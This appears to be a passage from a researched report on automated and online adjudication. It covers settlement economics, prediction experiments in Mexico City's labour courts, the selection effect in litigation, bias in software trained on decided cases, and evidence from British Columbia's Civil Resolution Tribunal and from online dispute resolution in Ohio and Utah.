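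Both sides were too confident. In the first phase of the experiment, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, while employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%. These estimates add up to 147%, although only one side can win. Many workers also knew little about their cases. Only 27% knew that the law entitled them to 90 days' pay, and up to half were wrong about whether their own lawsuit included a particular demand.

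The researchers trained statistical models on closed cases, using details such as the worker's wage, length of employment and type of lawyer. They then gave randomly chosen parties a one-page prediction for their case and spent about five minutes explaining it. In the first phase, in 2016, the page listed the probability of each way the case could end and the average amount workers had recovered in cases that ended that way. Judges, procedures and legal fees stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of better information from that of a cheaper or faster decision.

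In the first phase, about 11% of cases with a prediction settled on the day of the hearing, compared with 6% of those without one. The second phase covered only first hearings, where settlement was already more common. The prediction raised the settlement rate by 3.9 percentage points, from 16% without one, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

The prediction raised same-day settlements by 14 to 16 points when the worker was at the hearing, but had almost no effect when only the worker's lawyer was there. The overall increase was so small because the worker attended only about 18% of the time.

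The researchers assigned predictions at random, so the predictions' effect among workers who attended cannot be due to workers attending when a settlement was already likely. But if workers did attend for that reason, it could explain why predictions failed when the worker was absent. To check, the researchers used the court's random assignment of hearing times, since workers were more likely to attend the earliest and latest hearings. Adjusting for attendance in this way barely changed the result.

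Sadka and colleagues think the lawyers did not pass the information on. Private lawyers typically charged about $100 to file a case and took 30% of whatever the worker recovered. The typical lawyer in the survey had more than 30 cases, and so could take a chance on a better result in any one of them. A worker who had just lost a job had only one case and usually needed the money sooner. The effect appeared only in cases with private lawyers, where the prediction raised settlements by 19 points if the worker was present. However, there were few cases with public lawyers to compare.

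Some of the extra settlements would not have happened later without the prediction. Three and a half years on, when almost 90% of the cases had ended, the prediction had still raised the settlement rate by 11 percentage points for workers who had attended, compared with 13 on the day. The extra settlements mostly replaced judgments in which the worker would have won nothing. A leaflet that advertised the court's free conciliation service without making a prediction had no effect, so drawing attention to settlement alone wasn't enough.

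In a third phase, the researchers gave predictions to dismissed workers who had not yet hired a lawyer. Within two months, 39% of workers without a prediction had settled, and receiving one raised that share by 6.4 percentage points. According to the *Bargaining through Agents Podcast Transcript* (2025) from CSAE, an Oxford research centre, Sadka presented early results to the group preparing Mexico's 2019 labour law, which introduced a conciliation stage before workers could sue.

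These results are hard to apply to automated adjudication, mainly because cases that went to judgment in Mexico City typically took years, and more than half of the workers who won could not collect anything. Workers therefore had a lot to gain from settling once they understood their chances. Giving parties the same prediction might produce fewer settlements in a forum that decided cases within a month and where respondents paid the awards.

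### Optimism after seeing the prediction

People don't fully accept a prediction they don't like. Before seeing one, workers in the third phase put their chance of winning at 89% on average. Afterwards that average fell by only 6 points, although the models' predictions for workers in the earlier phases had averaged 33% to 41%.

Only 30% of the workers lowered their estimate. If none of the others raised theirs, those who did lowered it by about 20 points on average. This may explain how predictions could lead to a noticeable number of settlements while most people remained just as confident.

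A correction this small would do much less to encourage settlement if decisions were cheap. In the first phase, workers put their chance of winning at 79%, while employers' lawyers gave estimates that implied 32%. On a $10,000 claim, that 47-point gap prevents settlement unless a decision would cost the parties at least $4,700. Reducing the workers' estimate by 6 points lowers that threshold to $4,100, still far above the $400 that a cheap adjudicator might cost them.

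In Mexico City, workers' lawyers were about as overconfident as the workers. The researchers also told everyone that the predictions were averages from past cases, so a worker could easily think "my case is different". A trial run of the actual adjudicator on the worker's own evidence would be harder to dismiss, but nobody seems to have tested whether people would believe it.

### How predictable lawsuits are

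Predictions can narrow a disagreement only if they contain useful information. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, tried to predict how 102,721 American civil cases would end. At each of about 835,000 filings and orders, they estimated the chances that the claimant would win, lose or settle, using only the record up to that point. They trained their model on the older cases and tested it on the newer ones.

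The model predicted the right outcome for 61% of the test documents, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it made such predictions for only about one document in twenty.

The one-in-twenty figure suggests that Casey and Niblett's third alternative, using an algorithm only for clear cases, might cover very little of a court's work. The comparison is imperfect because Lera and colleagues also predicted settlements. Their model would assign a low probability to a win if the claimant was likely to settle, even if that claimant would almost certainly win before a judge.

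More information helped most in cases that were already fairly clear. Lera and colleagues compared the full model with a simpler one that used only basic facts, such as the area of law and the types of party. When the two disagreed about the clearest cases, the full model was right 90% of the time, but in the most uncertain cases it was no better than the simpler one. The predictions also didn't improve as more documents arrived, once the researchers accounted for how long each case would last.

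Injury and other tort cases were the most predictable, while business, intellectual property and property disputes were the least predictable. Forecasts may therefore be less useful in helping companies settle commercial cases.

These results probably understate what software could predict. The cases date from 2022 or earlier, and the researchers applied a standard statistical method to information that a language model had extracted from the documents. They had no access to evidence that the parties never filed. They were also predicting the behaviour of judges and opposing parties, and a consistent automated adjudicator could be easier to predict than either, especially if the parties could run it themselves.

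The relationship between predictability and settlement was less simple than the bargaining models suggest. Only about a quarter of the most predictable documents came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty, then fell to about a third among the least predictable. Lera and colleagues suggest that many of the clearest cases ended in default decisions or dismissals because one side had no real argument to make. Their measure also produces part of the pattern. The model's near-certain predictions are usually of a win or a loss, so settlements are bound to be less common among the clearest cases.

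### Predictions that only one side can see

A prediction can make settlement harder if only one party has it. Suppose the builder and the client have the same limited information about a $10,000 claim, and both put the builder's chance of winning at 50%. They agree, so they settle. Then the client gets a tool that shows the actual chance, which lies somewhere between 30% and 70%. The builder knows that the client has this information but can't see it. In Bebchuk's model, 25% of such disputes now reach a decision if C is $3,000, and 90% do if C is $400.

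The client could solve the problem by showing the builder the prediction, as in Gans's model, but the builder would have to trust it. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) describes software that an opponent would have little reason to trust. Colossus, a program that many American car insurers use to value injury claims, recommends a settlement range based on details of the injury. Each insurer adjusts it to suit its own settlement practices. Some have reportedly left large past payments out of the data or reduced every valuation by 10% to 20%.

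Insurers reportedly settled injury claims for about 20% less after adopting Colossus, software for valuing claims. This suggests that when one side controls the valuation, the other side may receive less. It doesn't show that the software predicted court decisions well, since an insurer could save much of the same amount by telling its staff to offer less. It also doesn't show whether more or fewer claims settled.

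Walmart has helped develop a system that reportedly predicts the outcome and cost of fighting each employment dispute or in-store injury claim, based partly on who the claimant's lawyer is. Engstrom argues that such a system lets a large company settle quickly with claimants who have strong cases and fight the weak ones. Better prediction then makes settlement more likely in some cases and less likely in others, and the company chooses which.

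Large organisations have an advantage here because they have records of thousands of confidential settlements, while an individual has one case. Lera and colleagues mention giving both sides access to the same tool as a remedy. This would reduce the advantage but not remove it, because the organisation would still have better data to put in.

### Running the adjudicator before filing

Both parties could run an automated adjudicator on their dispute before anyone files, which would let them predict its decision in a way they can't with a human court. Suppose the builder and the client have exchanged all their evidence and each can run the software. If it always gives the same answer, they both know whether the builder would get $10,000 or nothing. If the builder would get nothing, there is no reason to file, and otherwise the client might as well pay.

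Few of these disputes would reach a decision, but the parties would compromise little. When both sides thought the builder had a 60% chance of winning $10,000, they could settle for $6,000. With a predictable decision, 60% of builders would receive about $10,000 and the rest nothing. A count of settlements would include these payments, although the amounts would be almost exactly what the software would have ordered.

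Software whose answers vary from run to run would leave more room for compromise. In one version of Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in about 76% of runs. If adjudication software found for the builder that often, both sides could learn the odds by running it privately many times, but they still couldn't be sure of the result. Because they would agree on the odds, they could settle for about $7,600.

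Before a claim is filed, though, parties usually haven't seen each other's evidence. The builder's private run would leave out the client's photographs of the leak, and the client's would leave out the builder's record of the repairs. The builder's run might give the builder a 90% chance of winning, while the client's run gives the builder 20%. Each would trust the result because it came from the real adjudicator, and they could end up further apart than if they had guessed. They could also try several versions of their story and remember the one that did best. A joint run after the parties exchange documents would avoid most of this, but they would first have to do much of the work of a full case.

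A client may refuse to pay even when they know that the builder will win. The builder would then file to get an order that a court can enforce, and the client might not answer. A highly predictable forum could therefore issue many default decisions and have a low settlement rate, even though the two sides agreed about who would win.

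## Which disputes would still reach a decision?

Parties settle some kinds of dispute more readily than others, so the disputes that reach a decision are not a representative sample of all disputes. Economists call this the selection effect. Cheaper or more predictable decisions would change which disputes get decided as well as how many.

The classic account, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984), places every dispute on a line according to its facts. In a claim for unpaid building work, the line might measure the quality of the work. The legal standard is a point on that line, and the builder wins if the work reaches it. Both parties know the standard, but each can only estimate, with some random error, where their dispute lies.

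Suppose the builder estimates that the work exactly meets the standard, and so gives himself a 50% chance of winning. The client rates the work one standard deviation lower, roughly the typical size of an error, and so gives him a 16% chance. On a $10,000 claim, this 34-point gap is worth $3,400. If a decision would cost them $2,000 in total, they won't settle.

Suppose the work is plainly poor. The builder's estimate is two standard deviations below the standard and the client's is three. They disagree about the work by as much as before, but they now put the builder's chance of winning at 2.2% and 0.1%. That gap is worth only about $210, so they settle. Close disputes are therefore more likely than clear ones to reach a decision. But if a decision cost only $100, even this builder and client would seek one.

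### When claimants would win half

If parties could estimate the strength of their cases very accurately, they would disagree seriously only about disputes very close to the legal standard. About half of those would fall on each side of it, so claimants would win about half of the decided cases, whether the law favoured builders or clients. This result, known as the 50% prediction, also assumes that the parties have equal stakes and settle whenever both would gain.

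One side often has more at stake than the other. A doctor accused of malpractice may lose their reputation as well as pay damages, so they have more reason to settle a case that looks risky. Claimants should then win fewer than half of the cases that reach a decision.

Priest and Klein relied on diagrams and simulations. In *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, Lee and Klerman (2016) proved that the win rate approaches 50% as the parties' errors shrink towards zero, for almost any spread of disputes along the line. They also proved the prediction about unequal stakes. But contrary to a looser version of the theory, settlement only sometimes brings the win rate closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute were decided.

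Real courts are far from meeting the conditions of the proof. Judges end many American cases without a trial, so the settlement rate is lower than the 99% that Priest and Klein inferred from a trial rate of about 1%. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) puts the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the United States and often 20% or lower elsewhere. There is little reason, then, to expect a new forum's win rate to be 50%.

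In Bebchuk's model of private information, by contrast, only respondents with strong defences refuse to settle, so claimants win less often in decided cases than they would if every dispute were decided. As settlement becomes more common, the better-informed side's win rate approaches 100%. If each side has some private information, the results are closer to the original theory, and close disputes are still generally more likely to reach a decision (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018).

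### Evidence from court records

These theories are hard to test directly because nobody usually knows who would have won a settled case. David Studdert and Michelle Mello dealt with this by asking experts to review the files of both settled and tried malpractice claims. Klerman and Lee report that 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. Looking only at trials would therefore have made malpractice claims seem weaker than they were. Doctors know more than patients about the treatment and have reputations to protect, so the result doesn't show which theory is right.

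The selection effect is not always this strong. Another study that Klerman and Lee describe used confidential records from New York City cases in which lawyers took a share of the winnings. The average settlement was almost the same as the average trial result, with losses counted as zero.

Most studies measure only win rates, and nearly all of these find that the rates differ from 50%. In Japanese lawsuits over fatal car accidents, for example, claimants won about 80% of the time. But *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1993) found that win rates in American federal cases were close to 50% where trials were rare and often far from 50% where trials were common, which fits the theory.

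Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, reached a similar conclusion from about 500,000 cases in Taiwan, finding no support for the prediction that private information pushes win rates away from 50% as settlement becomes more common. They also found that settlement rates fell as the amount at stake rose, within each of Taiwan's three types of court procedure. Taiwanese lawyers mostly charge a flat fee, so larger claims cost less to fight relative to their value. The fall in settlement rates is therefore some of the best evidence for the bargaining theory's claim that the ratio of costs to stakes affects settlement.

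A 50% win rate could also come from a mixture of certain winners and certain losers. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) checked for this by training a language model to estimate the odds in US Supreme Court cases before the justices ruled. In the 2024–25 term, the estimated odds of reversing the lower court clustered slightly above 50%, and few cases were near-certain losers. That supports Priest and Klein, but the Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary disputes.

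### Three combinations of price and predictability

The table applies Priest and Klein's model to $10,000 claims. Greater predictability means smaller errors in the parties' estimates. In a balanced dispute, the facts lie exactly at the legal standard. In a clear one, they lie away from it by twice the initial standard deviation of those errors, so before predictability improves, a party who judged the facts correctly would give the weaker side about a 2% chance of winning.

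| Situation | Decision costs | Parties' errors | Balanced disputes decided | Clear disputes decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $4,000 | original size | 18% | 3% |
| Cheap but unpredictable | $400 | original size | 46% | 28% |
| Predictable but costly | $4,000 | halved | 18% | under 0.1% |
| Cheap and predictable | $400 | halved | 46% | 1% |

**Cheap but unpredictable decisions** make decided cases more representative of all disputes. Before the price cut, a balanced dispute is six times as likely as a clear one to reach a decision. Afterward, it is less than twice as likely. If decisions were free, parties would fail to settle whenever the claimant was more optimistic about the claim than the respondent. In this model, that happens in a random half of disputes, regardless of who deserves to win, so the decided cases would be a fair sample.

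When decisions are **predictable but costly**, clear disputes almost never reach one. The few rulings are mostly about close calls, which makes decided cases less representative of disputes overall.

**Cheap and predictable decisions** could make the sample of decided disputes more or less representative. In the table, a balanced dispute becomes about 40 times as likely as a clear one to be decided, so the sample is much less representative than at the start, despite the 90% price cut. But if the errors shrank by only a quarter, about 15% of clear disputes would reach a decision, and the sample would be more representative than at the start. In a forum that was both cheap and very predictable, the decisions in clear disputes might be mainly default decisions.

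These figures compare decided cases with filed ones, but a cheap forum would also change who files. Eisenberg and Farber (1997), in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, assume that the burden of litigation varies more among individuals than among companies. If so, the people who sue in an expensive court are mostly those who mind litigation least. Lower costs would bring in people who mind it more, so even a perfectly representative sample of the new filings would differ from a sample of the old ones.

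### How a win rate can change when the law has not

Bebchuk's model shows how misleading a change in the win rate can be. In the earlier $10,000 example, the claimant's chance of winning was equally likely to be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so claimants would win half the time if every dispute were decided. The table adds their win rate in the disputes that are decided. This rate depends on which side knows the claimant's exact chance of winning. The uninformed side makes the settlement offer.

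| Decision costs | Decided, out of 1,000 disputes | Claimants' win rate if the respondent knows more | Claimants' win rate if the claimant knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 250 | 35% | 65% |
| $1,950 | about 510 | 40% | 60% |
| $400 | 900 | 48% | 52% |

When the respondent knows more and costs are $3,000, only respondents who face a 30% to 40% chance of losing refuse to settle, so claimants win 35% of the decided cases. When costs fall to $400, respondents who face up to a 66% chance of losing also refuse, and the win rate rises to 48%. If the claimant knows more, the same fall in costs lowers the win rate from 65% to 52%. The new adjudicator applies the same law with equal accuracy in both kinds of dispute, but an observer might conclude that it favours claimants in the first and respondents in the second.

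Win rates have changed greatly, for reasons that are not fully understood, even when human judges decided every case. Lahav and Siegelman (2019), in *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate*, found that claimants won almost 70% of decided cases in US federal courts in 1985 but only about 30% ten years later. Changes in the types of case could account for perhaps 60% of the fall. They considered other explanations, including weaker claims, more aggressive respondents and less sympathetic judges, but none clearly accounted for the rest. A similar fall after the introduction of automated adjudication could easily be wrongly attributed to automation.

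Researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn from win rates. Klerman and Lee think win rates can reveal something about the law, because selection only partly hides the law's effects. They cite a study of job discrimination cases in which claimants won less often during recessions, when people with weaker claims were probably more likely to sue. Gelbach (2016) is more sceptical, and shows that any win rate is possible even when both parties' beliefs are highly accurate. The sceptical view seems safer for automated adjudication, because price, predictability and the mix of claims could all change at the same time as the decision-maker.

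Early figures from a new forum would be especially unreliable. Lera and colleagues found that cases with hard-to-predict outcomes lasted longer, so the first cases to finish are likely to be unusually predictable.

A before-and-after comparison of win rates therefore cannot show on its own whether software is accurate or biased. A better method would be to have experts review a sample of both settled and decided disputes without knowing the results, as Studdert and Mello did. A forum could also have human arbitrators and software decide the same cases independently.

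### Training software on decided cases

Selection also affects the training data for adjudication software. The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on past construction awards, which exist only for disputes that the parties didn't settle or abandon.

Suppose the client signed an approval for extra work in 100 disputes, and the builder would win 90 of them if all were decided. Clients settle 80 of the 90 they would lose and let the other 20 disputes go to a decision. Builders win 10 of those 20. A program trained only on those 20 decisions would estimate that a builder with a signed approval has a 50% chance of winning, when the true figure is 90%.

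Software that learns from the arbitrators' reasons could avoid some of this error. For example, the reasons might show that the builders who lost had done the work badly, and that the signature was otherwise decisive. The Association also refined its system with examples labelled by experts, which may help if they include the kind of disputes that usually settle.

Court records also miss some private settlements. In the data that Lera and colleagues used, claimants lost 44% of cases, won 22% and settled 34%, but a case counted as a loss if the parties settled privately and the record showed only a dismissal. Software trained on these labels would treat some claims as failures even though respondents had paid to settle them.

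Once the software starts deciding cases, it also changes the data available for training its successor. If clients know that it gives builders with signed approvals only a 50% chance of winning, they will stop offering $9,000 to settle. More of these disputes will then reach a decision, and the software's mistakes will be recorded as correct answers. Other mistakes could disappear from the record because they are predictable. If the software always misread a contract clause against builders, they would stop bringing claims under it, leaving few decisions that could reveal the error.

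### Rulings as precedent

A court's decision also helps people outside the dispute, because they can use it to work out their own rights. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, describe past rulings as a stock of capital that provides information. The stock loses value as circumstances arise that earlier judges didn't foresee, and courts renew it by deciding more cases.

In *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979), William Landes and Richard Posner argued that private judges would produce too few clear, published rules, because the parties pay to have their own dispute resolved and such rules mostly benefit other people. The argument also applies to automated arbitration, especially if awards are confidential or give only brief reasons.

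In public courts, a shortage of rulings may partly correct itself. As the law becomes less certain, parties disagree more, more disputes reach a decision, and the new rulings make the law clearer. Private awards that nobody else can read would break this cycle. Software that relied on public precedents could then be left with increasingly outdated ones, because its own decisions would not add to them.

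Predictability can also keep the law from changing. Stiglitz points out that the cases courts need to update a rule are often ones that would probably lose under it. If people trust a forecast that they will lose, they will settle those cases for little money or never file them. The few that reach a decision may also be less likely to succeed if software decides them, since GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than human judges did in Posner and Saran's experiment.

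Cheap decisions, even nonbinding ones, could produce much better information about ordinary disputes than courts do now. A $600 disagreement over a fence usually leaves no public record. A forum that decided thousands of such disagreements could reveal which terms cause disputes and how often each side wins, and software can write reasons for every decision at little extra cost.

Taiwan's courts give some idea of what such a record might look like. Filing costs about 1% of the amount claimed, and small claims that end in a judgment take a median of 50 days. In Chang and Hubbard's study, fewer than a quarter of the cases settled, even counting withdrawn claims as settlements, and half of the claims were for about $5,600 or less. The records also list the amount at stake in each case, which American court data rarely do.

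An automated forum would produce a similar public resource only if its operator published the decisions. Settlements would still be missing unless the parties reported them. Taiwan's courts refund two-thirds of the filing fee to parties who settle in court before judgment, so parties have a reason to put the settlement on record. An automated forum could offer a similar refund to parties who disclosed their settlement terms.

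## What happened when online tribunals and platforms made claiming easy?

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Canada's first online tribunal, opened in 2016 and now receives about 9,000 claims a year. It publishes most of its final decisions and refunds fees to many people who settle. People still decide its cases, so its record shows the effect of reducing the claimant's fee and effort, but not the effect of reducing the cost of producing a decision.

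### How the tribunal works

The tribunal began with condominium disputes and added small claims of up to $5,000 in June 2017 (its figures are in Canadian dollars). Its remit later grew to include vehicle accidents and intimate images shared without consent, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *About the CRT*. Most claims can go through four stages, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) sets out:

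1. The claimant answers questions in the Solution Explorer, a free online tool that gives legal information, offers template letters and finds the right claim form. The claimant then files, and the respondent answers.
2. The parties can negotiate on a private web page.
3. If they don't agree, a case manager on the tribunal's staff tries to help them. A tribunal member can turn any agreement into an order that courts will enforce.
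4. If they still don't agree, a tribunal member makes a binding decision, usually from evidence and arguments that the parties have uploaded.

According to Clicklaw's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Fees*, applying online costs $75 for a small claim of up to $3,000 and $125 for a larger one, and responding online is free. Most claims that go to a decision require a further fee, but people with low incomes can ask the tribunal to waive its fees. The tribunal almost never makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so the risk of paying them doesn't deter claims.

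The fees are low because taxpayers cover most of the cost. In 2024/25 the tribunal spent $14.6 million and closed 6,928 disputes, or $2,109 per dispute. Fees brought in about $635,000, roughly 4% of spending, so extra claims added little to the tribunal's budget for handling them.

Automating the decisions alone would not make the tribunal cheap either. Its members earned about $3.2 million in 2024/25, 22% of total spending. Most of the rest went on technology and on staff who check applications, manage cases and support the members. Replacing every member with software would save only about a fifth of the budget, plus some benefits and support costs, unless the software also took over the other work.

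The tribunal usually refunds the application fee if the parties settle before the decision stage, except in accident claims. Losing this refund adds to the decision costs, C, but $75 offsets a disagreement about the odds of only 2.5 percentage points on a $3,000 claim, compared with 15 points on a $500 claim. The refund should therefore matter mainly in the smallest disputes.

### What judges require of a cheap procedure

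Few losing parties challenge the tribunal's decisions in court. In 2024/25, its members made 1,598 final decisions, and people applied only 33 times for judicial review, in which a judge checks a tribunal's decision.

Two of the resulting rulings differ on how much procedure a cheap forum needs. In one, a condominium owner said the president of the building's council had approved some alterations. The tribunal found that nobody had authorised them and ordered the owner to reverse them. The court sent the case back, holding that a tribunal whose users represent themselves must consider whether it needs an oral hearing to establish the truth, even if neither side asks for one.

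In the other case, a homeowner complained about a ceiling repair but wouldn't let the contractor's expert inspect it. The tribunal relied on the homeowner's expert and ordered the contractor to pay $3,000. The court upheld the decision, noting that the contractor had never asked for an inspection order. It thought that requiring the tribunal to arrange an inspection without a request would conflict with the tribunal's duty to be quick and economical.

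A third case shows that a tribunal can repeat a mistake by following its own earlier decisions. The tribunal had ruled that an inflatable hot tub counted as "patio furniture" under a building's rules, partly because in earlier cases it had considered whether an item was easy to move. The province's Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that this test led the tribunal away from the ordinary meaning of the words. Such a mistake can last for years if few people go to court.

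### Where the extra claims came from

Claims rose by 66% in three years, but nearly half of the increase came from vehicle accidents.

| Claims filed | 2021/22 | 2024/25 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims | 4,175 | 5,737 | 1,562 |
| Vehicle accidents | 229 | 1,789 | 1,560 |
| Condominiums | 862 | 977 | 115 |
| Other | 43 | 303 | 260 |
| All claims | 5,309 | 8,806 | 3,497 |

Changes in the law contributed a lot to the growth in accident claims. The largest group is injury claims from accidents between April 2019 and April 2021, after which the province changed its compensation scheme. The tribunal began hearing disputes about responsibility for accidents only in September 2022. The "other" row includes 222 intimate-image claims, which the tribunal could not hear before 2024.

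Small claims are a better guide to the effect of easy filing, and they grew by 37% between 2021/22 and 2024/25. Even that figure overstates the trend, because 2021/22 was a slow year. The tribunal's totals imply that people filed about 4,600 small claims a year between June 2017 and March 2021, and the 2024/25 figure was about 25% higher than that.

The tribunal had offered online small claims since 2017, so its opening can't directly explain a rise that began five years later. More people may have heard of it, which is the reason the tribunal gives for expecting further growth. The province's population also grew, and AI drafting tools became available during the same period. The annual figures can't separate these causes or show how many of the tribunal's claims would otherwise have gone to an ordinary court. Li's comparison of Chinese cities with and without an internet court is more useful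 on that last point.

The tribunal received about 9,000 claims in 2025/26, 2% more than the year before, based on subtracting the previous year's running total from the latest one. The mix of claims also changed. Two of the tribunal's monthly reports from 2026 record 604 and 635 new small claims, compared with an average of 478 a month in 2024/25. The second report also records 10 new claims about injuries from the older accidents, down from an average of about 110. Small claims therefore seem to be growing faster than before, although two months of data are limited evidence.

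The Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) may receive more claims after a Court of Appeal ruling in August 2026. *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines* (Singh, 2026) reports that the court ruled that airline passengers can bring contractual claims for flight-disruption compensation to the tribunal and can transfer those claims to someone else. A company could therefore collect such claims and file them itself.

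### From five months to nine

The tribunal had 1,972 open disputes in March 2022 and 8,044 in March 2025. Its running totals imply that about 9,400 were open in March 2026. The average time to close a dispute rose from 150 days in 2022/23 to 208 in 2023/24 and 277 in 2024/25.

These averages understate the wait for people who want a decision, because they include claims that claimants soon withdrew and leave out those still in the queue. Shelley Lopez, the tribunal's chair, writes in *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do* that a typical small claim can take about two years from filing to final decision. For about six months of that, both sides have submitted everything and are waiting for a tribunal member.

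Lopez attributes the delays mainly to claims growing faster than funding. Labour disputes contributed too. A strike by the tribunal's staff in September and October 2025 cut the number of disputes closed in October by about 55%, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025).

For many claimants, the wait now reduces the value of a claim by far more than the fee does. Someone who would accept 80 cents today instead of a dollar next year would value a $3,000 award two years away at $1,920. That is a loss of $1,080, more than 14 times the $75 application fee. Under the filing rule, waits this long should have discouraged claims, yet the number of small claims kept rising. People may not have known how long they would wait, or may have expected the respondent to pay soon after receiving the claim.

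The tribunal puts intimate-image claims ahead of others, charges nothing for protection orders, skips the negotiation stage and closes these cases in 58 days on average. Members decided 69% of them in 2024/25, compared with 23% of all disputes. The bargaining models would predict this for free, fast decisions, but it is weak support for the models because most of these claimants need an order to get an image taken down, and no payment can replace that order.

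### Were more people settling?

The share of closed disputes that ended in a settlement or withdrawal rose from 33% in 2018/19 to 54% in 2024/25. Injury claims, 91% of which ended this way, raised the 2024/25 share. Without them it was 48%.

Small claims give a more consistent comparison over time.

| How small claims ended | June 2017 to March 2022 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
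| Settled or withdrawn | 37% | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Default or breach of the rules | 33% | 23% | 25% | 22% |
| Final decision | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| Tribunal refused the claim | 10% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Settlements and withdrawals increased mainly because defaults fell. The share of claims that ended in a final decision also rose slightly. Excluding defaults and refusals, 66% of small claims ended in a settlement or withdrawal in the first period and 67% in 2024/25, so people who took part were about as likely to need a decision as before.

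Even 67% is probably higher than the true settlement rate. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's statistics for one month of 2026 list 232 small claims as withdrawn and only 22 as resolved by agreement. Some of the 232 were surely settlements, because many people withdraw a claim once the other side has paid, and an order confirming the agreement costs $25. Other claimants may have lost patience or decided that their case was weak.

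Between 2022/23 and 2024/25, the average wait nearly doubled, but the share of small claims settled or withdrawn, again excluding defaults and refusals, rose only from 64% to 67%. That is a small rise, given that longer waits should push impatient claimants to settle for less or give up. Even this rise could have come from the queue, because disputes that settle leave it early, while those waiting for a decision don't yet count as closed.

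Some respondents did not choose to default. In 2024/25 the tribunal approved 73 of the 83 requests to cancel a default or a similar decision, usually because the respondent had never received the claim. The people who asked are a small and unrepresentative group, but their success rate is a reason for caution in automating default decisions, because an automated check of the claimant's paperwork may not show whether the notice reached the right address.

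### People who looked but did not claim

People used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times in 2024/25, and only 25% of those sessions led to a claim. According to the tribunal, this suggests that many people resolved their disputes on their own.

Nobody observed what users did after using the tool, because it is anonymous and the tribunal doesn't follow up. Some may have settled after sending one of the tool's template letters. Others may have learned that they had no case, gone to court, given up, or come back later for a second session. Some may have been respondents looking up the law.

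The ratio of claims to sessions varies widely by type of dispute. It is 28% for small claims and 14% for condominium disputes, but 75% for the older injury claims. Lawyers may have brought many of the injury claims and needed only the form. Condominium owners may have been checking a rule before a meeting.

The tool could still help show what happens to grievances that people never turn into claims. If the tribunal asked a random sample of users what they did next, it would learn how many had solved the problem and how many had dropped it.

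### Getting respondents to answer: Ohio and Utah

American courts have mostly used online systems for negotiation. The Markup's *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms* (2022) found more than 80 courts that had used online dispute resolution since 2016, most of them with software from one of two companies. These systems make it easier to respond to a claim as well as to make one, so researchers can use them to test whether people default because responding is too much trouble.

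*Platform Procedure* (Prescott and Sanchez, 2020) studied the small claims court in Columbus, Ohio, where more than 40% of cases ended in default. In October 2016 the court began letting people sued for unpaid city income tax negotiate with the city through an app-like website. The summons came with a postcard about the website. If either side ignored the website or stopped negotiating, the case went ahead as usual. Other small claims were not eligible, so they serve as a comparison group.

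Prescott and Sanchez estimate that the platform cut the chance of a default by 14.4 percentage points. The estimate falls to 8.8 points when they also account for whether the respondent was a business and for the respondent's gender and neighbourhood income, although a fifth of the cases lacked some of that information.

Both figures rely heavily on adjustments for trends over time, and the raw counts show a much smaller change. Among closed tax cases, the default rate fell from 48.8% before the launch to 45.4% afterwards, while in the other small claims it stayed at 46.7%. The difference between the two changes is about 3.5 points.

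The larger estimates are also hard to reconcile with how few people used the website. Respondents used it in only 90 of the 1,616 closed tax cases filed after the launch, and defaulted in 20 of those. Even if the other 70 would all have defaulted without it, that would account for a fall of only 4.3 percentage points. The postcard might have prompted some non-users to phone the city or go to court, but Prescott and Sanchez find an effect on non-users puzzling and say it may be a reason for caution. An effect of three or four points is more plausible than one of fourteen.

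The effect on settlement is unclear. Of the 90 cases, 51 reached an agreement online, and successful negotiations took about 13 messages on average. In the court's records, however, formal settlements in tax cases became less common and dismissals more common, relative to the comparison group. The records don't show which dismissals followed a private deal and which happened because the city dropped the case.

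Cases took about 14 days longer with the platform, perhaps because negotiating takes more time than defaulting. But this result was weaker and no longer statistically significant when the analysis included cases that were still open. Some evidence suggested that short cases had become longer and long ones shorter.

An earlier study, *Improving Access to Justice in State Courts with Platform Technology* (Prescott, 2017), found that the same company's software instead shortened cases in which the government accused people of minor offences. Courts also received payments sooner. These cases could end before the default deadline, so taking part didn't prolong them. Prescott co-founded the company and owns part of it, which he discloses in both studies. Michigan Courts has warned that independent evaluations in this field are scarce and that much of the published data comes from vendors or the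 programmes themselves.

Utah went further than Ohio by making the online process the default. From September 2018, the Utah Supreme Court's *Standing Order No. 13* (2018) applied the process to every small claim in the pilot courts. Respondents had 14 days to create an account or opt out, and a neutral facilitator could join the negotiation. Most of the cases were about debts.

In Law360's *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?*, Justice Himonas of the Utah Supreme Court said that under the state's online dispute resolution (ODR) project, the default rate fell from 71% to 54% and the share of respondents who took part rose from 14% to 25%. These were preliminary before-and-after numbers, so a change in the kinds of debt or in creditors' behaviour could account for some of the difference. The National Center for State Courts' *NCSC’s evaluation shows potential for Utah’s ODR project*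 (2020) reports that the average time to finish a case fell by five weeks for most cases, and that cases that didn't settle online needed fewer in-person hearings.

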